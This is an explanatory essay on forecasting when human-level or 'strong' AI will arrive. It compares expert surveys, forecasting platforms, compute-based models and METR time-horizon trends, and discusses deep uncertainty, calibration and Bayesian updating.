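# Reasoning about when strong AI will arrive when the evidence does not settle the date

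## What is being forecast, and what deep uncertainty means

Strong AI is artificial intelligence that performs at or above human level across nearly all cognitive work, including programming, legal drafting, scientific research and running a company. Forecasts of its arrival are called timelines. Strictly, a timeline is a probability distribution over years, giving the probability that strong AI arrives in 2030, in 2031 and so on, though people often shorten it to a single date. Governments, laboratories and researchers use timelines to decide what to fund, what to regulate and how fast to move. The evidence does not settle the year, and the people who have studied the question most closely disagree by decades.

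### Five forecasts

A standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and practised forecasters is at the late end of the range of forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts the median year among the panel's experts at 2050. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, is at the early end. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. The biggest factor in the group's update was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate.

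Others fall in between. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. The pooled forecast on the website Metaculus was about 2033 in early 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, expects 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Most of these forecasters write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

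| Forecaster | When | Target | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert panel | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050; 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 | Given that it happens before 2100 (80% likely) |
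| Toby Ord (Forethought) | First half of 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its aims were bad, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years | None stated |
| Metaculus (Sarma and colleagues) | Early 2026 | The site's own criteria, a lower bar than many definitions of AGI | Median about 2033 | None reported |
| Demis Hassabis (Tom's Guide) | October 2026 | "AGI", with no formal definition | 2028 or 2029 | None stated |
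| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | 10 November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

The panel's 2050 is later than it looks. It holds only if the event happens before 2100 at all, and the median expert gives that 80%. Multiply the two and the chance of arrival by 2050 comes to about 40%, which pushes the unconditional median into the late 2050s. (The sum is rough, because the median answers to two questions need not belong to the same person.)

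The gap between the panel's forecast and AI Futures' probably reflects more than a difference in definitions. AI Futures sets the higher bar for skill, top experts rather than the 90th percentile, yet its date is far earlier. The panel's question adds a price limit, commercial release and the agreement of the panelists, which might plausibly add a few years but are unlikely to add twenty. Half a year of news, including METR's estimate, also separates the two forecasts. But Sarma and colleagues find that large disagreements persist even among people with similar training, in the same organisations, looking at the same data.

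The conditions attached to a forecast also matter. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project settled on forecasting what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A government that might slow development cannot read such a forecast as an unconditional prediction. Hassabis's dates are even harder to use because he attached no probability to them and has acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to get governments, economists and the public to take the technology seriously.

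Not all close watchers of the field agree with AI Futures. Lifland and colleagues also think a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI, even if those researchers were the world's best. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability at under 50%, "but not so far under". The writer Ramez Naam is much more skeptical. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses OpenAI's and Google's internal data to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real work are far shorter than the well-known forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

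### What would count as arrival

"Strong AI" is a loose term, so forecasting it requires a more precise definition. Surveys of researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Katja Grace and colleagues, who surveyed thousands of AI researchers, say HLMI is reached when, in the wording Forethought quotes, "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". In their 2023 survey, the median year for an even chance of HLMI was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues count this 69-year gap among the survey's framing effects, so a survey date is hard to interpret without the wording of the question.

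Transformative AI is a different kind of target because it is defined by its effect on the world. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often turn this into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Ord uses a milder threshold, a doubling of the pace of scientific and technological progress. He chooses it because most plans need to produce results before the world changes that much, and those that mature later are likely to face serious disruption.

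HLMI could therefore exist inside one company for some time before transformative AI, in this sense, had arrived. Transformative AI could also come first, if a system with glaring gaps were still good enough at research to speed up science. Sarma and colleagues separate three moments: when a capability first exists, when companies build it into widely used products, and when its effects show up in productivity, jobs or security. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the delay for AI may not be as long. Still, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

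All of these thresholds are vague at the edges. Ord argues that terms like AGI are still useful from a distance, even if they work badly near the boundary, though some critics conclude that they are useless. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers on the ground can see the cloud and plan for it, packing ropes for the stretch where they will see almost nothing and cameras for the view from the top. As they climb, the mist thickens so gradually that nobody can say which step took them into the cloud, but later they are clearly above it. Ord thinks we have already reached the vague boundary of AGI, since an article in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that current systems qualify.

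This seems right, with a consequence Ord does not draw out. If people argue for three years over whether the threshold has passed, that matters little to a forecast like his own, with an interval that runs from 3 years to 100, but a great deal to AI Futures, which puts roughly half its probability inside fourteen months. AI's skills are also uneven, so it may be past the threshold in some and not in others, whereas the comparison assumes a single cloud. Hassabis lists learning from new experience, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved problems in systems that already do difficult mathematics.

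### How to read a distribution

An invented forecast, made at the start of 2027, is enough to show the vocabulary.

| Period | Probability of arrival | Per year | Total by end of period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| 2032–2036 | 25% | 5% | 35% |
| 2037–2041 | 15% | 3% | 50% |
| 2042–2061 | 25% | 1.25% | 75% |
| 2062–2086 | 15% | 0.6% | 90% |
| After 2086, or never | 10% | – | 100% |

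The mode is the most likely date, which here falls in 2032–2036, where each year has a 5% probability. The median is the date with half the probability on either side, the end of 2041. The 80% interval leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability, so it runs from the start of 2032 to the end of 2086. The right tail is the long stretch of later years, each with a low probability. Because of that tail, the median comes well after the mode, and this forecaster can consistently consider 2032–2036 the most likely period while thinking it 65% likely that strong AI will not have arrived by the end of it.

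Readers still confuse a forecast's mode with its median. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI arriving in 2027. In November 2025 they had to add a note explaining that 2027 had been their mode when they published and that their medians were somewhat later. A curve of Daniel Kokotajlo's that Ord reproduces had the same lopsided shape. It peaked in 2028 but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, with a median of 2030 and an 80% interval that ended after 2050. The November 2026 update has since superseded that curve.

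Whether a forecaster's numbers deserve trust is a matter of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things a calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, 70% happen. Checking this takes many forecasts with known outcomes, which is exactly what Sarma and colleagues find lacking for AGI. A single forecast can still earn a grade. The logarithmic score is

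S = ln *p*

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what in fact happened. Scores nearer to zero are better, and a forecaster who gave no chance at all to the actual outcome scores minus infinity.

For changing a forecast when news comes in, the standard tool is Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

H is a hypothesis, such as that strong AI arrives before 2030, and E is a new piece of evidence. P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(H | E) is its probability after. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the probability of the evidence overall. The arithmetic is easy, but P(E | H) is hard to estimate for strong AI, because two competent people can look at the same test result and disagree about how strongly to expect such a result if strong AI were near.

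### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for chances that people can measure, either by symmetry, as with dice, or by counting cases, as an insurer does. He used "uncertainty" for situations too singular to measure. John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in 1937. He wrote that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, but that the prospect of a European war is, as are the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention. He saw no scientific basis for any calculable probability on such matters: "We simply do not know." He added that people have to act anyway.

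The term deep uncertainty comes from research on public decisions, much of it by Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND. They apply it where the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, one or more of three things: the right model of how the system works, the probabilities to put into it, and how to value the outcomes. Knight and Keynes were concerned with what a person can know, but the RAND definition also covers what a group can agree on, so deep uncertainty can exist even when every member of the group has a firm probability. A person can therefore describe AI timelines as deeply uncertain and still give a probability distribution for them, as Ord does. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that under such conditions, advice that rests on predictions can undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions.

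Throwing a die is an example of what Knight called risk. Everyone accepts the same model, a die with six equal faces, and the same probability for each face. The players don't know how the next throw will land, and arguing would not help them predict it.

An election is messier to forecast. Forecasters build different models from polls, past results and the state of the economy, and they may differ by ten or twenty percentage points on a candidate's chance of winning. But they can learn to handle most of the uncertainty through practice, because they agree on what winning means and when the vote will happen, can test their methods on earlier elections, and find out within weeks who was closer.

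People disagree about strong AI starting with the model. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used three methods to estimate when AI could replace a company's human programmers. The methods were based on the speed-up that AI gives programmers, AI companies' revenue, and the length of the tasks AI can complete. They gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat reassuring. Less than three months later, the forecasters read METR's estimate as showing an acceleration that even their most aggressive model had given a chance of under 4%, so the agreement between methods had not shown that the shared picture was right. People also disagree about probabilities, as the five forecasts above show, and about values. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written of superintelligence and the "glorious future", as Kokotajlo and colleagues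 note. There are also no earlier arrivals to count. The arrival of strong AI therefore fits all parts of the RAND definition, though "we simply do not know" would be too strong if it meant that the evidence has no bearing on the date.

One of two common responses to this position is confident dating, which puts nearly all the probability on a narrow span of years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in February 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would come "almost certainly no later than 2030". This is confident dating because it leaves so little probability for other dates, not because the date is early. Ruling out any arrival before 2060 with the same firmness would also qualify. A person with good reasons can expect an early or late date while still leaving real room for others.

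The other is dismissal. In an account that Forethought summarises, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner recalls that long timelines used to mean there was no sign of AGI in the next thirty years, so work on controlling advanced AI was premature. This reasoning treats a lack of evidence for an early arrival as evidence against one, and concludes that there is no need to prepare.

People can also say which evidence is missing, keep open every date the evidence allows, and still act. For thezvi, a plan is not good if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it counts on the crucial events happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer.

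## What evidence bears on the date and what is missing

Forecasters draw on four main kinds of evidence about the date: surveys of AI researchers, forecasting platforms, models of how much computing power AI developers will be able to buy, and trends in what AI systems can do. All four are relevant, but none measures how far away strong AI is. To derive a year from any of them, a forecaster has to add an assumption that nobody has been able to check.

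### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The largest survey, in October 2023, had 2,778 participants, all of whom had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI research venues (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). An earlier preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the response rate as 15%, which is normal for a survey of this size.

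Two of the questions were about when AI could surpass people at everything. On the question about tasks, 1,714 people estimated when HLMI would be feasible. On the question about occupations, 774 people estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which Grace and colleagues call full automation of labour. Respondents to both were told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

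Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The medians of 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations are the years when the averaged curves reach 50%.

The two dates are hard to reconcile. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, perhaps only the work of joining the tasks together remains, and automating that should not take another 69 years. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupations question followed several about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking through specific cases may have made people more cautious. The preprint adds that some people may have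 pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not "tasks", or may have answered about adoption despite being told not to. Sarma and colleagues describe the occupations question as being about economic deployment as well as capability, although its wording excludes deployment.

The blogger thezvi argues more bluntly in *AI Impacts Survey* that respondents did not think very hard about the questions. This is probably a large part of the answer. Taken literally, the two dates describe a world in which machines do everything better than people, including AI research, and then very little happens for two generations. Whatever the explanation, the choice between two nearly equivalent questions moved the date by almost three times the 24 years between 2023 and 2047.

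Smaller changes in wording also matter. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents when the chance would reach fixed levels, such as 50%, and asked the other half how likely the outcome was within fixed periods, such as 20 years. For HLMI, the even chance was 17 years away among people who gave years and 34 years away among people who gave probabilities. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the published 2047 gives them equal weight. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* also pools the tasks and occupations questions, and arrives at a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range represents what these researchers believe more fairly than any single year.

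AI Impacts published the newest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, using answers it collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the survey team sent 19,874 invitations to people who had published at the same six venues and received 2,052 responses, about 10%. The date by which HLMI has an even chance of arriving moved to 2042, and the equivalent date for all occupations moved to 2098.

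| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI (all tasks) | Years away | Even chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

The gap between the questions has narrowed to 56 years but is no easier to explain. The survey team also thinks the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues it was drawn from. Those researchers see the newest systems first, but they also have the most reason to believe in them.

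The HLMI forecasts have moved earlier, but the reason is less clear. Between 2022 and 2023 the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the forecasts for 32 individual tasks moved one year earlier on average. If researchers had learned that particular skills were arriving much faster than they thought, the task forecasts should have moved more. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence on timelines for Open Philanthropy in 2016, suggested that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years. Anything sooner seems to need a visible path, and anything later sounds overconfident. All four HLMI dates in the table fall in that range. But he also found that older forecasts had moved later by about a year for every year that passed, whereas the recent ones have moved earlier, so researchers are responding to something.

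A much smaller poll shows how much a lower bar for AGI changes the answers. In October 2026 the online publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as matching a well-trained human across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought it already existed and another 43.7% expected it within five years. But 52.4% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. These shares total more than 100%, so at least 18% must have said AGI needed a breakthrough while also saying it existed or would arrive within five years. Someone can expect a breakthrough within five years, but breakthroughs are hard to date.

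A survey, then, measures the beliefs of people who know the technology well. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents, though experts in AI, have no known skill at forecasting. The respondents may also not know how much they disagree. Their individual forecasts ranged very widely, but only 10% said their view of HLMI's timing differed "a lot" from the typical researcher's.

### Forecasting platforms

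Platforms such as Metaculus improve on surveys because each question has written conditions for when it counts as settled, and forecasters can revise their answers whenever news arrives. Once a question is settled, the site can compare old forecasts with what happened and find out which forecasters are accurate.

But the forecasters built their records on questions that closed within months or a few years. No question about strong AI has closed, and someone who is well calibrated on next year's election may not be on a technology with no precedent. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for the thresholds Metaculus uses have gone from about 50 years away to about five, as of 2025. Strong evidence can justify a shift that large, but the shift suggests that the forecasters who started at 50 years did not allow enough for what happened next.

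Accuracy in the short run may not show whose long-run forecast to trust. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted that year's progress about as well as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. So people can agree about next year's test scores and still be decades apart on when strong AI will arrive, because they disagree about what follows from the scores.

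A question's written conditions create another difficulty because an observer must be able to check them. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel therefore asks its members to predict what the panel itself will later say. Readers commenting on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* pointed out that these predictions are not probabilities of the event. The institute reworded its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to say that progress by 2030 most resembles the "rapid" scenario.

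The distinction matters because experts with different beliefs about rapid progress can give the same answer. Suppose one expert is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. Another thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. Both answer 23%, though she gives rapid progress no chance and he gives it a 23% chance. The panel's median of 2050 for AGI has a milder form of the same problem, because that question also depends on what most panelists agree has happened.

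### Computing power and the brain

A third approach starts from computing power, or compute. AI systems have improved as developers trained them with more compute, so if we knew how much strong AI needs, we could estimate when someone will be able to afford it.

The best-known attempt is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy, usually called "biological anchors", which forecasts transformative AI. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train such a system, so she used quantities from biology as reference points. The low end is the computation a human brain does on the way to adulthood, about 10^24 operations (roughly 10^15 a second for about a billion seconds). The high end is all the computation that nervous systems did over the course of evolution, perhaps 10^41 operations. Her estimates for training an artificial network of about the brain's size fall in between, and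 vary with how long the system must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. She spread her probability over these anchors and reserved some for the possibility that none of them was right.

She then projected what developers could afford, from the falling price of hardware, improvements in algorithms and growth in spending. The forecast follows from comparing the two:

P(arrival by year *y*) = P(compute required ≤ compute affordable in year *y*)

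Her median was about 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040.

The estimated arrival date depends heavily on which anchor is used. Suppose better hardware, better algorithms and bigger budgets together multiply the compute a developer can effectively use by ten every two years. Each extra factor of ten in the compute required then delays arrival by two years. The brain and evolution figures are seventeen factors of ten apart, so they give dates 34 years apart, even if future chip prices are known exactly.

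The model's forecast of available compute is stronger than its estimate of the compute required. Sarma and colleagues count compute trends among the inputs with predictive value, because they follow from the economics of hardware and because large investors are betting on them. Muehlhauser had explained most of the problems with estimating the requirement four years before Cotra's report. Estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude, and the brain does not work much like a computer. Better algorithms and more hardware can substitute for each other, so no fixed amount of compute corresponds to a given ability. Most of the AI scientists he spoke to expected software to be the bottleneck. He noted that engineers had probably had a honeybee's worth of computing power for some time but could not build a robot that could live like a honeybee.

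Cotra's model addresses some of this by including algorithmic progress explicitly and by spreading the compute requirement over a huge range, where earlier extrapolations had picked one figure for the brain. But it has no observation connecting an amount of compute to transformative AI, because no developer has trained a transformative system. The anchors are reasonable guesses about where the requirement might lie, and no experiment shows whether they are relevant.

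### Trends in measured capability

The last kind of evidence comes from testing AI systems directly, but ordinary benchmarks are of limited use for this. Sarma and colleagues note that systems often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release, after which it cannot measure further progress. A score of 90% also doesn't translate naturally into jobs or research.

METR's time horizon is an attempt to avoid both problems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI systems. Systems usually succeed on tasks that take people a few minutes and fail more often as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to each system's results to find its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is much shorter.

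METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that the longest horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

From these numbers anyone can produce a date. Take 2,000 hours as the target, roughly what a full-time employee works in a year. If *H*₀ is the horizon now, *H*₁ the target and *T* the doubling time, then

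time to target = *T* × log₂(*H*₁ / *H*₀)

Starting from 12 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of about 167 to reach 2,000 hours, which takes about 7.4 doublings (log₂ 167). At 89 days per doubling, it gets there in 657 days, or 1.8 years, in late 2027. At 196 days per doubling, it takes 4.0 years and gets there in early 2030.

A model fails about half its attempts at tasks as long as its 50% horizon, and few employers would accept that failure rate for a year-long project. Going from an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours to one of a year would take 9.3 doublings. The table is based on the assumption that the 80% horizon grows at the same rate as the 50% horizon.

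| Doubling time | Period it comes from | From 12 hours at 50% success | From 3.1 hours at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 1.8 years | 2.3 years |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 2.6 years | 3.3 years |
| 196 days | Since 2019 | 4.0 years | 5.0 years |

The calculation is not very sensitive to the target. Requiring ten work-years instead of one would add 3.3 doublings, which would take ten months at the fastest pace and under two years at the slowest. The choice of doubling time matters more. Someone who thinks that something changed in 2024 would naturally use the recent pace, while someone who distrusts short series would use the long-run pace, and the data are not enough to show which is right. All three doubling times are probably slightly too short, because a correction METR made to its modelling in March 2026 cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

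The arithmetic gives a range of about two to five years, much narrower than the surveys give, but it has two large problems.

One problem is that the trend has left the range METR can reliably measure. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, at "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It published figures for a newer OpenAI model in June but did not consider them robust. Going from 12 hours to 16 takes only 0.4 of a doubling, so the other 7 of the 7.4 doublings needed to reach a work-year horizon are beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Those 7.4 doublings are almost as many as the doublings from GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023, to Opus 4.6. The more recent METR estimate that impressed Lifland and colleagues may well mean that horizons are growing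 faster too, but it concerns Anthropic's pace and does not extend the measured curve. Measuring a work-year horizon directly would require skilled people to complete tasks that each take a year.

The other is that nobody has established that a work-year horizon amounts to strong AI. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. An employee's year, by contrast, includes working out what the task is, noticing when it has changed, persuading colleagues and remembering months later what went wrong. A system might reach 2,000 hours on METR's measure and still be bad at these things. Strong AI might also need a horizon much shorter than 2,000 hours, since an organisation could split a year's work into week-long pieces and have AI systems check each other. Naam's argument about real work supports the more cautious reading, but nobody has determined how much to discount the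 published horizons.

Forecasters who use the METR trend often know its limits. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The early end of that range comes from the METR trend and several similar indicators. The dates from 2034 onward come from factors the trend leaves out. AI may need a kind of continuous learning that current workarounds cannot imitate, improvement may be harder at the top of the human range because there is less to train on, and a shortage of compute around 2028 may slow everything down. AI that does AI research could instead speed up the trend, and he calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his model. His forecast therefore depends less on the measured curve than on his judgement about what it omits, which seems appropriate.

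### An audit of the record

Fabricio Costa, an independent researcher, tried to forecast AI milestones from public data on compute and capability. Costa (2026) reports that he built the database but concluded that the data could not support the forecast without strong extra assumptions. He instead published an audit of the data, *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, as a preprint with evidence up to 12 August 2026.

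The audit covers 62 AI systems. Of these, 27 are closed, meaning that outsiders can use them only through the company, and 35 are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. Forecasting capability from compute requires systems with both a public estimate of training compute and a public METR horizon, and Costa found seven. All 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but none has a horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 have a horizon but no compute estimate, including every closed system from 2026 in his sample. Companies have stopped publishing training compute, which is the number most needed to compare a model like Cotra's with results.

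Of 71 substantive quantitative results in the database, 52 (73%) come from METR. Costa calculates that the results are as concentrated as if they had come from fewer than two equally large sources. METR's results share tasks, procedures and modelling choices, so an error in any of these would affect all 52, and their agreement with one another is not independent confirmation.

The 73% figure probably overstates how much the database depends on METR. It holds both a 50% and an 80% horizon for 26 systems, which makes exactly 52 results. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 26 of 45, or 58%, which is still a heavy dependence on one organisation.

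Costa also compared METR's old set of tasks with the current one, using the seven systems that have horizons on both. On average, one doubling on the old set corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39. Progress therefore looks faster on the new set, where a doubling time of 89 days would correspond to about 107 days on the old. Seven systems are too few to settle the size of the effect. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 systems measured on both sets.

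None of this shows whether strong AI is near or far off. Costa chose the 62 systems partly for his planned analysis, so his percentages describe his database, not the whole field. He had only public evidence, and the companies presumably know their own training compute and have far more test results. The lack of overlap between the compute and horizon data invalidates forecasts that derive one from the other. It does not affect the extrapolation above, which needs only horizons and release dates, but the dependence on METR and the change of version do. Costa rejects the conclusion that forecasting is impossible. He objects to forecasters who publish a narrow range of dates that reflects the scatter around a curve but not the doubts about what the curve measures.

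The audit does weaken the argument that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence for earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues make this argument, observing that surveys, prediction markets and compute models have all moved that way. But these methods are only partly independent. In 2016, Muehlhauser already suspected that well-known hardware extrapolations had influenced the experts whose opinions seemed to confirm them. Today METR's graph feeds into Alexander's forecast and the AI Futures Project's, and many people who answer surveys or forecast on platforms have surely seen it. Perhaps each of them would have moved towards earlier dates without the graph, but we can't tell that from their agreement alone.

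### Which gaps can close

More money and cooperation would fill some of these gaps. Companies could disclose training compute, at least to an auditor. METR or someone else could measure horizons for open-weight systems, whose compute is already public, and a second organisation could build its own long tasks to check for the same trend. Whoever replaces a test could run a few dozen systems on both versions. AI Impacts could put the tasks and occupations questions to the same people and ask them to explain any difference, which would cost very little and might resolve the strangest result in the literature. More field studies could show how a horizon measured on tidy tasks carries over to ordinary work. Companies could also keep consistent records of how much of their own research AI does, which Sarma and colleagues consider the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains.

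Better measurement would make the trends more trustworthy and could rule out some forecasts. For example, if horizons stalled at a few weeks for several years, the late-2027 date from the extrapolation would clearly be wrong. But we still could not get a date from the trends, because we would not know what level they have to reach. How much compute strong AI needs and which horizon is long enough are facts about a system that does not exist yet. We also cannot know yet whether the last obstacle will be an ability that nobody is testing, since tests can cover only the obstacles that someone has thought of.

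Only some of the evidence about AI's effect on AI research is available now. Researchers can measure how much today's systems speed up the work, and these measurements will become more informative as the systems improve. But once AI does nearly all the research, progress might accelerate sharply or be limited by a lack of compute, and the early stages may not show which will happen.

We can't judge how good today's forecasters are until strong AI arrives, and even then a single outcome will be a poor test of their calibration. Earlier predictions of AI whose dates have passed, such as those in Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's database, were mostly made by other people using other methods. Suppose one forecaster gave 2031 a 5% chance and another gave it 15%, so that both considered it unlikely. If strong AI came that year, the second would get the better score, but we wouldn't know whether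 she had understood more or been lucky.

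## Stating ignorance as a broad probability distribution

A forecaster who accepts that the evidence does not fix a year can still say which probabilities would be too high. Luke Muehlhauser did this in a 2013 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. He thought it unreasonable to be 70% confident either that AI was less than 30 years away or that it was more than 100 years away, and wrote that anyone confident of either was "pretending to know too much".

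His reasons were mostly about how little evidence anyone had. AI researchers get no feedback on their long-range predictions, so they cannot learn to make better ones. Hardware had followed smooth trends, but nobody could say when the software would follow. He also listed events that might speed up or slow down progress, such as an end to the steady fall in the price of computing, a breakthrough in neuroscience, a collapse of society, or a race between countries like the one that followed Sputnik. He did not know which of these would happen, or in what order.

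Admitting all this still tells a reader something about the date. The forecasts below are invented, and show what the two limits allow.

| Forecast made in 2013 | Before 2043 | 2043–2113 | After 2113, or never | Within the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly within a generation | 90% | 8% | 2% | No |
| Probably thousands of years away | 5% | 10% | 85% | No |
| Probably within a generation | 65% | 20% | 15% | Yes |
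| Equal thirds | 33% | 33% | 33% | Yes |
| Almost certainly in the 2070s | 1% | 98% | 1% | Yes |

The view in the second row has had defenders, including the MIT computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who told MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2009 that "a few thousand years" seemed more reasonable to him than one to ten decades. If Aaronson was 70% sure of that, Muehlhauser's limits exclude his view. The limits also imply a chance of more than 30% that AI arrives within a century, which is a large chance for anyone deciding whether to think about the subject.

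The last row shows that a forecaster who is practically certain strong AI will arrive in the 2070s satisfies the limits, because they rule out confidence about the near future and the far future but not about the years between. Muehlhauser surely didn't mean to permit that. A full statement of ignorance would need another limit, perhaps on how much probability any one decade can have.

### What could justify a change of mind

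About twelve years later, MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* took a different position. It says the institute would not be surprised if superintelligence came in two or five years, but would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. "Surprised" is not a precise probability, but if it means a chance of about 20%, MIRI was giving superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving by about 2045. In 2013 Muehlhauser had said that 70% was too high a probability for a less demanding milestone by 2043.

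This need not be an inconsistency, because a limit like Muehlhauser's depends on the evidence of its time. The size of the change is easier to judge with Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds after = odds before × P(E | arrival by the mid-2040s) / P(E | later arrival)

Going from 50% to 80% means going from odds of 1 to 1 to odds of 4 to 1, so for someone who started at 50%, the evidence since 2013 would have to be four times as likely if superintelligence is coming by the mid-2040s as it would be otherwise. Someone who started at 30% needs a factor of about nine, and someone who started at 65% needs about two.

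Muehlhauser had said that a trend can help predict when strong AI will arrive only if progress on some measure is regular enough to extrapolate and some level on that measure implies strong AI. Computer chess met the equivalent conditions for a much narrower goal, since programs had improved steadily for two decades and beating the world champion was a clear endpoint. When David Levy asked 43 participants at the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship when that would happen, one named the right year, 1997, and 28 named a later one, while people who extrapolated the trend got it almost exactly right.

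For strong AI, METR's time horizon is the best candidate for a regular measure, but nobody has established how long a time horizon would correspond to strong AI. MIRI doesn't claim to know this threshold. It says it has no formal method for calculating a year, and describes attempts to match amounts of computing power to human-level intelligence as almost purely speculative.

MIRI relies instead on two less exact kinds of evidence. One is that the old reasons for expecting a long wait no longer hold. Twenty years earlier, researchers had pointed to image recognition, translation, programming and the game of Go as things AI could not do, and AI can now do all of them. This is only moderate evidence of an early date, because even if superintelligence arrives in 2080, there would be an earlier period when AI can translate and program.

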